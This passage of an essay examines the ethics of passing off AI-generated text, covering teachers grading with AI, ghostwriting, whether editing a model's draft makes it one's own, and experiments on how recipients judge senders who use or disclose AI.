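Hill describes students who say they are paying to learn from people, not from a program they could use for free. Labelling every slide would not answer that complaint. Students can also buy a textbook for far less than $8,000, but they pay a university for people who choose what to teach, explain it, answer questions and mark work. At Northeastern, Arrowood's notes replaced little of this, because he taught his classes by discussion. The students at Staffordshire had a stronger case, because both the slides and the voice explaining them could be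 synthetic. What teachers do with the time they save also matters. Professors told Hill that chatbots helped them cope with overwhelming workloads, and they could use the time saved on slides to answer students' questions.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers the charge of hypocrisy in *Can I Use A.I. to Grade My Students’ Papers?* (2024), from his advice column in the *New York Times Magazine*. A junior-high-school English teacher had written to him about an essay assignment for which pupils signed a contract not to use AI. Some colleagues then had an AI platform grade the essays within minutes, which the teacher thought hypocritical. Appiah replies that pupils write essays to get better at writing and thinking, whereas teachers already know how to grade and "don't need the practice". He judges the platform by whether it assesses the essays reliably and helps pupils improve. He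 still wants the teacher to review its comments, check that she agrees, and note problems to discuss in class.

This seems right but incomplete. Rules for learners often don't apply to the people teaching them. A violin teacher can play her class a recording, but a pupil who plays a recording instead of practising will not learn the violin.

The reply works less well in other cases, though. Grading shows a teacher what her class has misunderstood, even if it doesn't make her any better at grading. *To Use or Not to Use* (Gao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) analysed a survey in which one student worried that teachers who used AI would be less aware of where their students stood. Reviewing every script, as Appiah advises, would deal with much of this problem but use up some of the time saved.

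The reply also assumes that the rule for students exists to make them practise, but Stapleton's syllabus listed unauthorised AI use under dishonesty. If the rule exists because people should not present a machine's work as their own, it is much harder to explain why it should bind only students. The design students in *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), who drafted their own AI policy, asked for teachers to be as open about using AI in "teaching, grading, or creating assignments" as students had to be. They did not ask for permission to do whatever their teachers did.

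A teacher could fairly answer that students should disclose more about their AI use than she does, because she has to judge what they can do and nobody is grading her. But students also rely on her, and they need to know whether she has read the material she gives them and the work they submit.

Some students apply a different standard to their teachers' use of AI than to their own. Of the 156 students in Gao and colleagues' analysis, 56% thought they should be allowed to use AI in assignments, but only 37% thought teachers should use it to grade them. About a quarter approved only of their own use, and about 6% approved only of their teachers' use. The data came from an online survey, so the percentages may not hold for students in general. The students who approved only of their own use aren't necessarily being unfair, because a student who uses AI to revise an essay may still want a person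 to read it.

### Greeting cards and form letters

A printed birthday card is the most familiar way to send somebody else's words outside the classroom. The recipient knows that the sender did not write the verse, and the card company's name is on the back. She correctly takes the card as a sign that he remembered the date and picked something he thought she would like. If he adds a line by hand, she assumes he wrote it himself.

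Now suppose he asks a chatbot for a birthday poem and sends it to her in a text message. Without the printed card, she has no reason to think he didn't write it. She would be just as mistaken if he had copied the verse from a card onto plain paper. But if the card company had used a model to write its verses, hardly anyone would be misled, since most people have no idea who writes them.

Unlike a card, a chatbot's poem can also mention her allotment and her bad knee, which makes it look more like the sender's own work. The details at least show that he remembered them, as they would in a generated apology.

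Form letters are usually easy to recognise because they are vague. A job applicant who reads that the company "received many strong applications" knows that the other rejected applicants got the same sentence. With a model, the company can send 500 different letters, each praising something in that applicant's CV. If she reads that the panel was impressed by her work at a hospice, she will reasonably believe that somebody on the panel noticed it, and she may spend a weekend applying again next year. If nobody opened her application, the standard letter would have misled her less.

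People may also object to a generated letter from an institution when its source is disclosed. In February 2023, Vanderbilt University emailed its students about a fatal shooting at Michigan State University. Anderson, in *If using ChatGPT is cheating, what about ghostwriting?*, describes a tiny note at the bottom saying that the text was paraphrased from ChatGPT. Students objected at once, and the university soon apologised. One senior found it sick that administrators had a computer write about community because they couldn't "be bothered to reflect on it" themselves. The students might well have accepted an email that a press officer wrote for a dean to sign, because somebody would still have had to think about the shooting.

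### Speechwriters and ghostwriters

Politicians regularly deliver speeches that somebody else wrote. Alexander Hamilton ghostwrote George Washington's Farewell Address, and the White House hired its first speechwriter in the 1920s. But in 1961 the communication scholar Ernest Bormann called ghostwriting a deception "akin to plagiarism", because the audience judges a speaker's ability and character by someone else's words.

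Świątczak-Wasilewska (2024), in *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*, surveyed twenty speechwriters, mostly for governments and businesses. Most of them rejected Bormann's view, which one called "ridiculous". They see themselves as specialists, like accountants, who help a busy person say what that person already thinks. A Swedish prime minister's speechwriter reported knowing what the prime minister wanted to say after "hours and hours of dialogue", and said that the prime minister had never said anything he didn't believe.

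The other common defence of ghostwriting is that audiences know about it. In *I was a ghost*, an essay in the magazine WORLD, a former speechwriter for the chemical company Du Pont says everyone knew that its top executives did not write their own speeches, so nobody was deceived. Others at the company did read the speeches, and he remembers taking one through ten drafts while senior vice presidents checked his work.

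The custom of not crediting speechwriters during a speech gives some reason to doubt that audiences know about them and don't mind, and speechwriters have an obvious interest in defending their work. As Świątczak-Wasilewska notes, the scholar Jerry Tarver observed that most speeches would be much less effective if the speaker ended by thanking the speechwriter. Perhaps the thanks would only distract people, as when an actor steps out of character. But listeners may also know that speechwriters exist and still, while listening, give the speaker credit for a good line.

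Even the speechwriters in the survey saw a problem when the speaker hardly takes part or delivers a speech that lobbyists wrote. *Is there an ethical distinction between ghostwriting and speechwriting?*, on the speechwriters' website Pro Rhetoric, quotes the media blogger Dan Kennedy, who draws a related line between speeches and newspaper articles. He says a candidate has to speak the words of a speech aloud but might never see an opinion piece that appears under his name. Someone who sends a chatbot's email without reading it hasn't seen the words sent under their name either.

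The convention also covers only certain people. Most people expect a prime minister to have a speechwriter, but not their own brother. Until recently they had no reason to, because a good ghostwriter can charge hundreds of thousands of dollars. Chatbots have given everyone a cheap ghostwriter before most readers have learned to expect one. This is fairer in one way, since people without money can now get help that celebrities have long bought. But if a man sends his sister a generated message and defends it by saying that prime ministers use speechwriters, he is relying on a convention she has never heard applied to him.

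Hidden ghostwriters are a better comparison, and people have long been uneasy about them. Anderson found the word "ghostwriting" in a 1908 newspaper article about a writer who earned $5,000 for helping a society woman with a book. In the mid-twentieth century, scholars could still use "ghostwriting" and "forgery" interchangeably. In 2023, the actor Millie Bobby Brown published a novel written with a ghostwriter, and one reader told her that she should be ashamed and that the ghostwriter's name belonged on the cover.

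In the late nineteenth century, a sculptor went to court to deny that his assistant, whom the newspapers called a "ghost", had made the works he took credit for. The judge said that an artist could honestly accept some mechanical help, but that accepting it beyond a certain point was dishonest. He then made the sculptor produce a bust on the spot as direct proof that he knew how.

Hidden ghostwriting can mislead readers about more than the named author's skill. Kristi Noem, the former US Secretary of Homeland Security, blamed her ghostwriter for a passage in her memoir indicating that she had met the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. Readers of a memoir assume that the author remembers what it describes, whoever wrote the sentences. A reader's comment on Language Log's *Academic ghostwriting* (2010) gives a second-hand account of a practice that could do more harm, at an agency where the commenter's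 friend worked. Drug companies hired the agency to write medical articles, and its writers would then find an expert to approve an article and appear as its author. A doctor who read such an article would think that an independent expert had reviewed the evidence, when the company selling the drug had paid for the text.

If ghostwriting has always been objectionable, comparing it to passing off generated text gives people a reason to object to both. People who accept ghostwriting usually do so only where the audience doesn't need to know what the named author can do alone. The magazine Commonweal points out in a post on ghostwriting that politicians can use ghostwriters openly, but a Notre Dame student who hires one to write a paper can be expelled, and having paid for the work is no excuse.

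A human ghostwriter interviews the client and may notice inconsistencies in a story. A chatbot may not do either unless someone asks, so a sender who types one line may get a finished letter without answering any questions about what he thinks. *The Speechwriter's Code of Ethics*, also from Pro Rhetoric, tells speechwriters to serve listeners as well as the speaker, and to confront a client who wants to include false or misleading material. It holds them responsible for their sourcing, including anything from AI, but they need to share that sourcing only as openly as their clients demand and expect.

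Unlike a ghostwriter, who is an author, a chatbot may be only a tool. *Why You Can't Cite ChatGPT*, a post on the blog Inframethodology, argues that a model only predicts likely strings of words, so nobody is expressing anything until you decide that the words say what you mean. After that the words are yours, and citing the model would be like citing a thesaurus. A teacher can therefore hold students responsible for whatever they hand in, even if they blame the chatbot for a bad argument.

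That rule about responsibility is sensible, but readers can be wrong about a text even when the right person takes responsibility for it. If a professor signed a page of generated praise without opening a student's essay, the professor would be fully responsible for every word, but the student would still be wrong to think that somebody had read her work.

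## Can a writer make generated text their own by checking and editing it?

A professor who signs generated feedback without reading it has no good way to justify it to the student who receives it. But if she reads the essay, checks every sentence of the model's comments, deletes two comments, rewrites another and agrees with the rest, she can say that the judgments are her own and that she takes as much responsibility for the feedback as if she had written it.

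This defence rests on endorsement: accepting every claim in a text after thinking about it, and being ready to explain and defend each one. It answers TsviBT's objections about reputation and questioning, and should also satisfy Moran. But people can sincerely say they endorse a text when they don't.

### Neel Nanda and the LessWrong moderators

Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, made this defence to LessWrong's moderators in the comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. The new policy required authors to label text that a model had written or substantially edited, and he asked whether this included his posts. He often dictates a complete rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his past writing and instructions to keep his voice, and then edits the result. He had written several popular posts with substantial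 LLM help, and he thought readers would take a label as a sign to ignore them as slop.

One moderator wanted posts to remain testimony, and said that labels showing how much AI an author had used would not achieve that. Nanda suggested that authors could instead declare that they stand by a piece "as much as if I'd written it myself". He said most of the wording in his posts was his own and that he would cut any false testimony the model added.

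The moderators broadly accepted the standard but did not trust writers' declarations that they had met it. "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call", one wrote, especially as models become more persuasive. New users submit posts every day that contain such a declaration and are still mostly slop. The moderators said that experienced, highly rated users also misjudge whether they endorse a model's text, though less often.

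They had no complaint about Nanda's own posts, which scored zero on the site's detector. They saw tidying a transcript as quite different from drafting, and drew the line somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. One of them told Nanda that his posts were fine as long as he really endorsed their content.

The moderators' experience is some evidence because they read a great many submissions, but they did not measure how often writers get this wrong. They are also more likely to notice failures, because they never find out about a model's draft that an author edited so well that nobody suspected it. The detector score shows only that Nanda's prose doesn't look generated, not that he agrees with all of it.

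Nanda's method has a big advantage over prompting with a few notes, because he has to put the whole argument into words before the model changes anything. Grunewald (2026), in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*, objects to AI drafts even when they start from dictated thoughts, because he thinks people work out much of what they believe while they write. He quotes the editor Clara Collier, who says that when she can't get a transition between two points to work, she often realises that they don't belong together. A model given her outline would probably join them smoothly, and she might never notice the problem. She could truthfully say that the ideas were hers, but she would have dropped one of them if she had written the piece herself. Someone who talks through an argument for half an hour has a fair chance of noticing such a problem, and a much better chance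 than someone who types six bullet points.

### How a model's edits change what a text says

Even if the ideas are settled and the writer only wants help with the language, the model can change what the text says. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, give an example from a student's essay, which they asked a Claude model to edit for grammar:

| | Student's draft | After the grammar edit |
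|---|---|---|
| Reason | "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" |
| Conclusion | "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" | "America is not ready for self-driving cars until we can implement them efficiently" |

The student thought the advantages were too small. In the edited version, the drawbacks are no greater than the benefits, which is a reason to go ahead, so the conclusion no longer follows. The model also removed "perhaps" and added a condition about efficiency. A student who only glanced over the edit could easily miss all three changes, because the two versions look alike and have nearly the same conclusion.

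Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 essays that students had written in 2021, along with an expert's comments on each, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They converted every draft into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The students' revisions shifted these numbers slightly and in various directions. The models' revisions shifted them more and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make only minimal edits. Those minimal edits also cut pronoun use by 31% to 56%, which made the essays less personal.

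The numbers probably reflect style as well as meaning, so they don't show how many claims changed. The students also had no chance to reject the models' edits, so the experiment can't show how many a careful writer would have accepted.

Changes in certainty are easier to measure. Writers use hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", to show how sure they are, and a sentence usually reads well without them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings. They used another model to judge which version sounded more certain. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the original. Across this task and another, in which the models rewrote the findings as news, three of the five raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The other two did both about equally often. In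 one radiology report, a lung disease was only a possible explanation for what the scan showed, but a model stated it as the cause.

Many of these differences are probably slight, because the 129 people who judged a sample of the pairs often disagreed with each other. When the models reworked whole abstracts, certainty changed less often, in 15% to 25% of the claims, but it rose at least three times as often as it fell. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve certainty, it rose about as often as it fell, but it still changed in about 40% of the single-sentence paraphrases.

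Asking for livelier prose is riskier. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a test in which models had to make carefully hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". They overstated the evidence in all 45 cases. The word "compelling" encourages exaggeration, but an author who wants a paper accepted might well use it. Rules against unsupported claims reduced the rate only to about 60%.

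*SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words became 22.8% rarer in the abstracts of published machine-learning papers after LLMs came into use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed about as common. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) reports that hedging also declined in abstracts on AI, statistics and quantitative biology but increased in medical ones. Authors' habits may have changed for reasons other than LLMs, and some authors may be restoring the caution that models remove.

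### Would the writer notice?

Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks reading a draft is a poor substitute for writing one. He sees a "huge cognitive difference between nodding along while reading something" and producing it. It is easy to accept a word already on the page that is only roughly right, whereas a writer who has to find the word must first decide what she means.

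Grunewald asked Claude Fable 5 for a short paragraph about AI chip smuggling, a subject he knows well, and found fault with most of it. For example, the paragraph described the chips as compact, which is true but hardly matters, because smugglers usually move whole servers and get them through customs under a false label. Grunewald also thinks the low end of the paragraph's range for the number of smuggled chips is almost certainly wrong. He says he probably wouldn't have spotted most of these problems if he had known less about the subject. His prompt was a single line, so a writer who supplied detailed notes might find fewer faults, though Grunewald says notes don't remove the problem.

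Writers also forget what they originally said. In *Dancing With the Shoggoth*, a non-native English speaker describes dictating to Claude while walking his dog and realising that it sometimes reworded his sentences. He usually missed the changes because he couldn't remember the exact phrases he had used ten minutes earlier. A LessWrong commenter who also dictates to Claude had not noticed it adding or omitting any points, but a writer who had forgotten what they said might not notice such changes. Keeping the raw transcript helps only if the writer compares it with the edited text.

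A second model can make the comparison, but it may approve changes that it should reject. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed the strength of one claim in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent", and asked four models whether the altered passage kept the original meaning. When nothing else had changed, one of them, a DeepSeek model, wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages. When another model had also reworded the surrounding sentences, the DeepSeek model wrongly approved 60 of 77. In one case it identified the change from "often" to "always" but approved it as minor.

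The other three models also made more mistakes after the rewording. But when Kaliutau gave them a short checklist of things to look for, such as qualifications and words about frequency, the DeepSeek model wrongly approved only 1 of 78. The rewording may also have changed the meaning in other ways, but those changes would have been further grounds for rejection. A writer who uses a model to check a text should therefore ask about each hedge and quantity, because models miss too many changes when asked only a general question about meaning.

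People can catch such problems when they know the facts. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) looked at how clinicians revised AI-drafted medical notes. Among 62,811 passages they replaced, they added hedging to 4,803 that had none and removed it entirely from 3,135. These clinicians were clearly reading the drafts critically, though the figures don't measure how many errors they missed.

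Writers can avoid much of the difficulty by using a model only as a critic. Thomas (2026), in *How I use AI on this blog*, sums up his method as "AIs identify problems and I fix them myself". Grunewald also accepts AI line edits if a person deliberately approves or rejects each one. Reviewing each edit takes longer than accepting a finished draft, but the writer has to think about every change.

### Feeling that a text is yours

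Lightly editing a generated text may do little to make people feel that it belongs to them. In July 2022, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, had 30 people each produce four postcards from New York. Each person wrote one, changed up to 30 words in a generated one, chose one from three generated versions, and accepted one unchanged. On a scale from "me" to "AI", they rated the generated cards as belonging much more to the AI than the one they had written. Editing a card made them feel more in control than choosing or accepting one, but it did not significantly increase their sense of ownership.

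Even so, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author of each kind of generated card. Most listed only themselves. Draxler and colleagues call this gap between what people felt and what they declared the AI ghostwriter effect. In a second experiment, 96 people chose authors from a list that included the AI, and 71 named it, but 25 still left it out. The design of the form may therefore have made a large difference.

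The participants had not made the trip, so they could not have vouched for the memories on the cards, no matter how many words they changed. Use.AI's survey suggests that people may feel differently about a report on their own work.

A writer can also be satisfied with a text that doesn't express their view. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. The 27 who relied on it heavily rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without access rated theirs, but were about as satisfied with the result. The share of neutral essays was also 69% higher in this group. The other 28, who used the model lightly or not at all, wrote essays much like those of people without access. Participants chose how much to use the model, so people without a strong opinion may have relied on it more.

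Culbreth distinguishes taking responsibility for a text from creating it. Culbreth's example is a blog post about a survey of people who use the programming language Rust. Its author heavily edited a generated draft and took full responsibility for the result, but some readers still felt deceived. Culbreth argues that if the "skeleton" of a text comes from the model, it keeps shaping the editor's thinking, so changing individual sentences or paragraphs is not enough. In *I'm Begging You* (2026), the columnist Bret Stephens likewise tells people not to pretend that editing an AI draft "somehow makes it your own".

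This distinction matters more to some readers than to others. Someone who reads the Rust post to learn what programmers find difficult mainly needs a person to take responsibility for the findings. A reader who wants to know how the author thinks learns less, because the order of the points and the space given to each may have come from the model. Writers can check those choices too. *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text* (Alpert, 2026) sets out a policy for engineers at the company Clay that makes authors responsible for a text's emphasis as well as its ideas. An author who restructures the model's draft and rebuilds the argument has done much of the work of writing it.

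### Writing in a second language or with a disability

The endorsement defence is especially important for people who know what they want to say but struggle to write it. For example, a scientist may have a sound result but not enough English to describe it. Kusumegi and colleagues' figures suggest that many scientists were in this position before LLMs, and Cowgill and colleagues' experiments suggest that the help can benefit readers too.

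Disabled people were using software to help them write long before chatbots. Draxler and colleagues note that developers originally built predictive text for people with motor or cognitive impairments, who could select a whole word instead of typing every letter. Someone with dyslexia may need an hour to write a paragraph but only a moment to tell which of two sentences expresses what she means. Endorsing a sentence depends on that judgment, so she can fully endorse one she would have struggled to write.

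Some strong opponents of AI writing accept its use for translation. *Writing with AI is Stupid* (Lambda Land, 2026) calls LLMs "amazing for translation and accessibility" but still argues that people should not let them do the writing. Grunewald suggests that people write in their own language, have AI translate the text, and preferably say so. He has the impression that models keep more of the precision when they translate than when they draft from bullet points. That is plausible, because a complete original already contains every claim and hedge. A bilingual colleague can also check the translation against it.

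Another suggestion is that writers send their own rough draft instead. Mills (2026), in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, says that he stops reading much sooner when he suspects an LLM than when he sees typos. A friend or a forum reader may well also prefer clumsy English to text that seems generated. But a journal may reject clumsy English, and Wiles and colleagues' experiment with jobseekers suggests that an employer may too.

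Both suggestions are therefore harder for some writers to follow than for others. A writer with a disability may have to reveal it to explain why she used a model. Checking the text is also harder for second-language writers, who may not notice the difference between "this could explain the result" and "this would explain the result". They have a good reason to use a model, but an overstated claim still misleads the reader.

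### A test of endorsement

A sender can test whether they endorse a generated text by asking three questions about each claim:

1. Could I explain it, and say how sure I am?
2. Do I know why it is there?
3. Could I answer a follow-up question without the model?

Suppose a warehouse manager is about to send her director a generated report that says "staff turnover rose mainly because of the new shift pattern". She can explain the claim if she knows how many people left and what they said when they resigned. If she wants the director to change the shifts, she also knows why the claim is in the report. Then she imagines him asking whether people left for the new, better-paying warehouse across the road. If she has never considered this, she doesn't yet endorse the word "mainly". She can look into it, or write that the shift pattern was one of the reasons people gave.

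The test also applies to claims that a writer found with a model's help and put into their own words. A LessWrong commenter proposed a similar standard with a post about solar storms in mind. The post's author had used LLMs for research, and the moderators had recommended it to readers. Another user showed the post to an expert, who said the plasma physics was "mostly wrong". A moderator who had defended the post then conceded that it probably contained more errors than he would have liked, though he still thought its main thesis was sound.

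Another commenter pointed out that people who write without AI can fail the test too. Anyone who has written an email in a hurry has probably included something they couldn't defend. But they chose the words themselves, so the email still shows what they were inclined to say.

Writers often misjudge whether they really agree with a generated text, so it is better to answer the questions with the text closed, or to have a colleague ask them. LessWrong's moderators similarly invited authors of heavily AI-edited posts to message them for a second opinion before publishing. This is unnecessary for a note about a meeting room, but it is worth the time for a reference, a medical explanation or a report that could cost somebody their job.

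Even if the sender passes the test, readers may still believe something false about him, such as that he is as witty as his dating profile. When a belief like that matters, he also needs to say where the words came from. Łukasz Stafiniak did this by sharing the byline of *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (2026) with Claude.

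## Do recipients notice, and what do they think when they find out?

Stafiniak's readers could see from the byline that Claude had helped him. People who receive ordinary emails or text messages seldom get such a clue, and experiments suggest that they rarely suspect AI. If they learn that a chatbot wrote a message, they will probably think much less of the sender.

### Do people suspect AI?

Readers can miss generated text because they can't recognise it or because they don't think to look for it. The psychologist Andras Molnar writes in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written* that most people can't reliably recognise it, even with detection tools. To find out whether people think to look, Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 American adults in November 2024 to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex.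 The email was a thank-you message from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a data analyst's cover letter, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four, and the researchers had edited them slightly. Participants did not know that the study was about AI.

Zhu and Molnar then gave participants different information about how Alex had produced the email and asked them to rate Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and thoughtfulness. They combined the ratings into a score on which 0 is the average for all participants.

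| What participants learned about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word without AI | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex might have written it or might have generated it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot generated all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

People who learned nothing about the email thought as well of Alex as people who knew that Alex had written it. The gap between 0.43 and 0.39 is small enough to be chance. But people who knew that a chatbot had generated the email thought far less of Alex. The difference was 1.69 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. (A negative score means that people rated Alex below the average, and they may not have actively disliked Alex.)

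The ratings also give a rough idea of how suspicious people were. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot wrote the email, her rating might fall a tenth of the way from the score for a human-written email to the score for a generated one. Those scores are 1.33 apart. People who knew that AI was a possibility rated Alex 0.26 below the human-written score, which suggests they put the chance at about 19%. For people who learned nothing, the same calculation gives a figure close to zero, and only about 6% even at the far end of the 95% confidence interval.

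Some of these readers may have suspected AI but given Alex the benefit of the doubt. Zhu and Molnar point out that wrongly accusing a friend can do more damage than being naive.

Zhu and Molnar call the impressions overly positive because 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message to somebody in the previous two weeks. The comparison is loose, because someone who polishes one email every two weeks with a chatbot still writes nearly all their own messages, and probably few people send a chatbot's text unchanged, as Alex supposedly did. A suspicion of one in five may even be too high for a randomly chosen message. But readers who never consider that a message might be AI-generated will be wrong about every generated message they get, however rare such messages are.

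Participants underestimated how many people use AI to write or edit messages. On average, they guessed that 42% of Americans had ever done so, but a larger share of the participants themselves had done so in the past two weeks. For their own friends, relatives and close colleagues, they guessed 34%.

Dolan (2026), in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 other Americans. The new messages were a social media post about an internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile. Again, people who were told nothing about a message assumed that the sender had written it. Molnar was most surprised that people who often sent AI-written messages were no more suspicious than anyone else.

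Suspicion seems to depend heavily on the setting. Molnar told Dolan that he and his university colleagues may not be typical, because they have to watch for AI in students' work. When Morris and Maes told learners that a human assistant had written their feedback, nearly half didn't believe it. The learners were waiting for comments to appear on a website, where an automatic reply is an obvious possibility, but few people suspect one when a friend apologises for missing dinner.

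### Why known AI use counts against the sender

In the second experiment, participants also rated how much time and mental effort the sender had put in, and how accurately the message reflected his feelings. They gave lower ratings on all three when they knew that a chatbot had written it. The lower ratings for mental effort and accuracy statistically accounted for the whole penalty, as one would expect if people take the effort behind a message as a sign of sincerity. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself, because people who have just decided they dislike a sender may rate him lower on everything else.

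Zhu and Molnar summarise an early experiment by Glikson and Asscher (2023) in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, if the sender had written it with AI. The effect was weaker when the sender had used AI only to translate the message or correct its grammar.

A reader could think less of a sender for using AI for either of two reasons. She may think that only a cold person would let a chatbot apologise for him. Or she may think that she can no longer learn much about him from the apology, so she returns to her earlier opinion of him. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, designed two studies with a total of 399 participants to separate these explanations.

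In the first study, 119 people imagined planning neighbourhood events with a friend called John. One of them had organised an event with the other's help, and people at a community meeting harshly criticised it. John then sent a text that either apologised or blamed the participant. Half the participants saw a label under the text saying that John had written parts of it with AI.

Each participant rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and then how likely a cold person would be to do so. Khadpe and colleagues divided the first rating by the sum of the two. For example, someone who answers 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one gives the message a score of 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. Equal ratings give a score of 0.5, which means that the message doesn't help the participant tell warm people from cold ones. A score below 0.5 means that the message suggests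 coldness.

The apology scored 0.75 on average without the label and 0.50 with it. If you treat the ratings as rough probabilities, a reader who was already 60% sure that John was a warm person would become about 82% sure after reading the unlabelled apology, but would stay at 60% after reading the labelled one. The blaming message scored 0.39 without the label and 0.50 with it, which suggests that the label made blame weaker evidence of coldness, though this change was small enough to be due to chance.

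In the second study, 280 people rated John's warmth directly, on a scale from 1 to 7. Khadpe and colleagues added two messages, one in which John thanked the participant for a successful event and one in which he boasted about it.

| Message | Warmth without the label | Warmth with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

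John seemed clearly less warm when he had used AI to thank someone or apologise, but not when he had used it to boast or blame. This supports the idea that people treat a message written with AI as weaker evidence of the sender's character. If they simply disapproved of using AI, he should have seemed less warm every time.

These results don't show that AI makes blame easier to take, because the small rises for boasting and blame could easily be chance. People also rated the unlabelled boast and blame messages near the middle of the scale. They hardly thought John was cold, so there was little bad impression for the label to reduce. A harsher message would be a better test.

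Weaker evidence of warmth can't explain everything either, because people also rated John as less competent when they saw the label, at 4.09 instead of 4.70 on average across the four messages.

Khadpe and colleagues asked people who had seen the label why they thought John had used AI. Most of the 145 reasons they gave were generous. About half were that he needed help finding the right words, and others were that the subject was sensitive or that he was short of time. Only 11 were about laziness, and 9 were about disregard for the other person.

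By contrast, people who knew that a chatbot had written Alex's emails often called Alex lazy and insincere. One likely reason is that John had AI help with parts of a text, while Alex sent a whole AI-written email unchanged. That makes it much easier to believe that John had something to say and couldn't find the words.

### The kind of text and the amount of AI

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, varied how much AI was involved and the kind of text. Each of their 261 Japanese participants read four texts from a set of 18, which included a letter to a friend in hospital, a campaign speech, a diary entry, an encyclopedia article and a guide to operating equipment. After rating the author, participants learned what percentage of the text AI had written or edited, from 0% to 100%, saw those sentences highlighted,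 and rated the author again.

The more of the text readers attributed to AI, the less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable they found the author. Trust and liking fell furthest for personal messages, such as letters of thanks or encouragement. Compared with factual descriptions, trust fell about a third of a point further per question and liking half a point further, on a seven-point scale. Competence ratings fell less for personal messages than for factual descriptions. This makes sense if people expect an encyclopedia article to show its author's knowledge and a letter to a sick friend to show care.

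Even a small contribution from AI could make an apology seem insincere. One participant, who thought AI had contributed 10% of an apology letter, wrote, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere". Another, who saw the same percentage on instructions for industrial equipment, thought AI had only filled in what a person had left out, and didn't change the rating. The most common type of comment explaining a rating described AI as acceptable help, usually when it had supposedly written less than half the text.

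In fact, GPT-4o had generated all 18 texts, and the researchers had chosen the highlighted sentences at random. One participant still thought the highlighted parts contained more technical terms. In 132 of the 929 comments, people complained about a mechanical or unnatural style, although they had just read and rated the same words. Some may have noticed the style the first time, but people who are confident that they can recognize AI writing may sometimes think a text sounds like AI only after they learn that AI wrote it.

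Participants who said they knew more about AI reacted less severely. Some other participants gave higher ratings when they learned that the author had used no AI, so writers who don't use it may gain a little by saying so.

Some AI help with a work email may do little harm to the sender. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, showed 547 people an email or a social media post in favour of remote work. People who believed the sender had written the email alone rated his trustworthiness at 5.53 out of 7. Those who believed he had used AI to refine and present his thoughts gave him 5.38, a difference that could be chance. Those who believed AI had written it without any oversight gave him 4.11. They were also less willing to use its information when forming their own opinion, even though the information was the same.

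On social media, AI help did lower trust, from 5.59 to 4.80. Sahebi and colleagues found no overall difference in trust between work emails and social media posts, though they had expected people to trust the emails more. Perhaps people accept AI help with an email because tidying one's English is a normal part of office work, while they expect a post to be spontaneous. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers also made the email more formal than the post.

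### Admitting it and getting caught

A recipient who would never have suspected AI may think less of a sender who admits using it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, people had less trust in someone who disclosed AI use than in someone who didn't. University of Arizona News reports that, besides the fall in students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

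Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked the output. Whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory also made no difference. Trust fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it still fell. Sahebi and colleagues' result for work emails is a partial exception, but at most 100 people read each version of the email, so the researchers could have missed a small drop in trust.

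Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector, than when the person admitted it. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may still be the better policy.

For a sender who cares only about being trusted, whether to admit using AI depends on how likely he is to get caught. Suppose admitting it would lower a reader's trust in him by 10 points and getting caught would lower it by 20. On average, he would then keep more of her trust by staying quiet unless the chance of getting caught was above 50%. For one email, the chance may be 5%. But if he sends her twenty generated messages, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing him, the chance of getting caught at least once is 64%. Staying quiet is therefore much riskier with someone he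 writes to often, such as his wife or a close colleague, than with a stranger.

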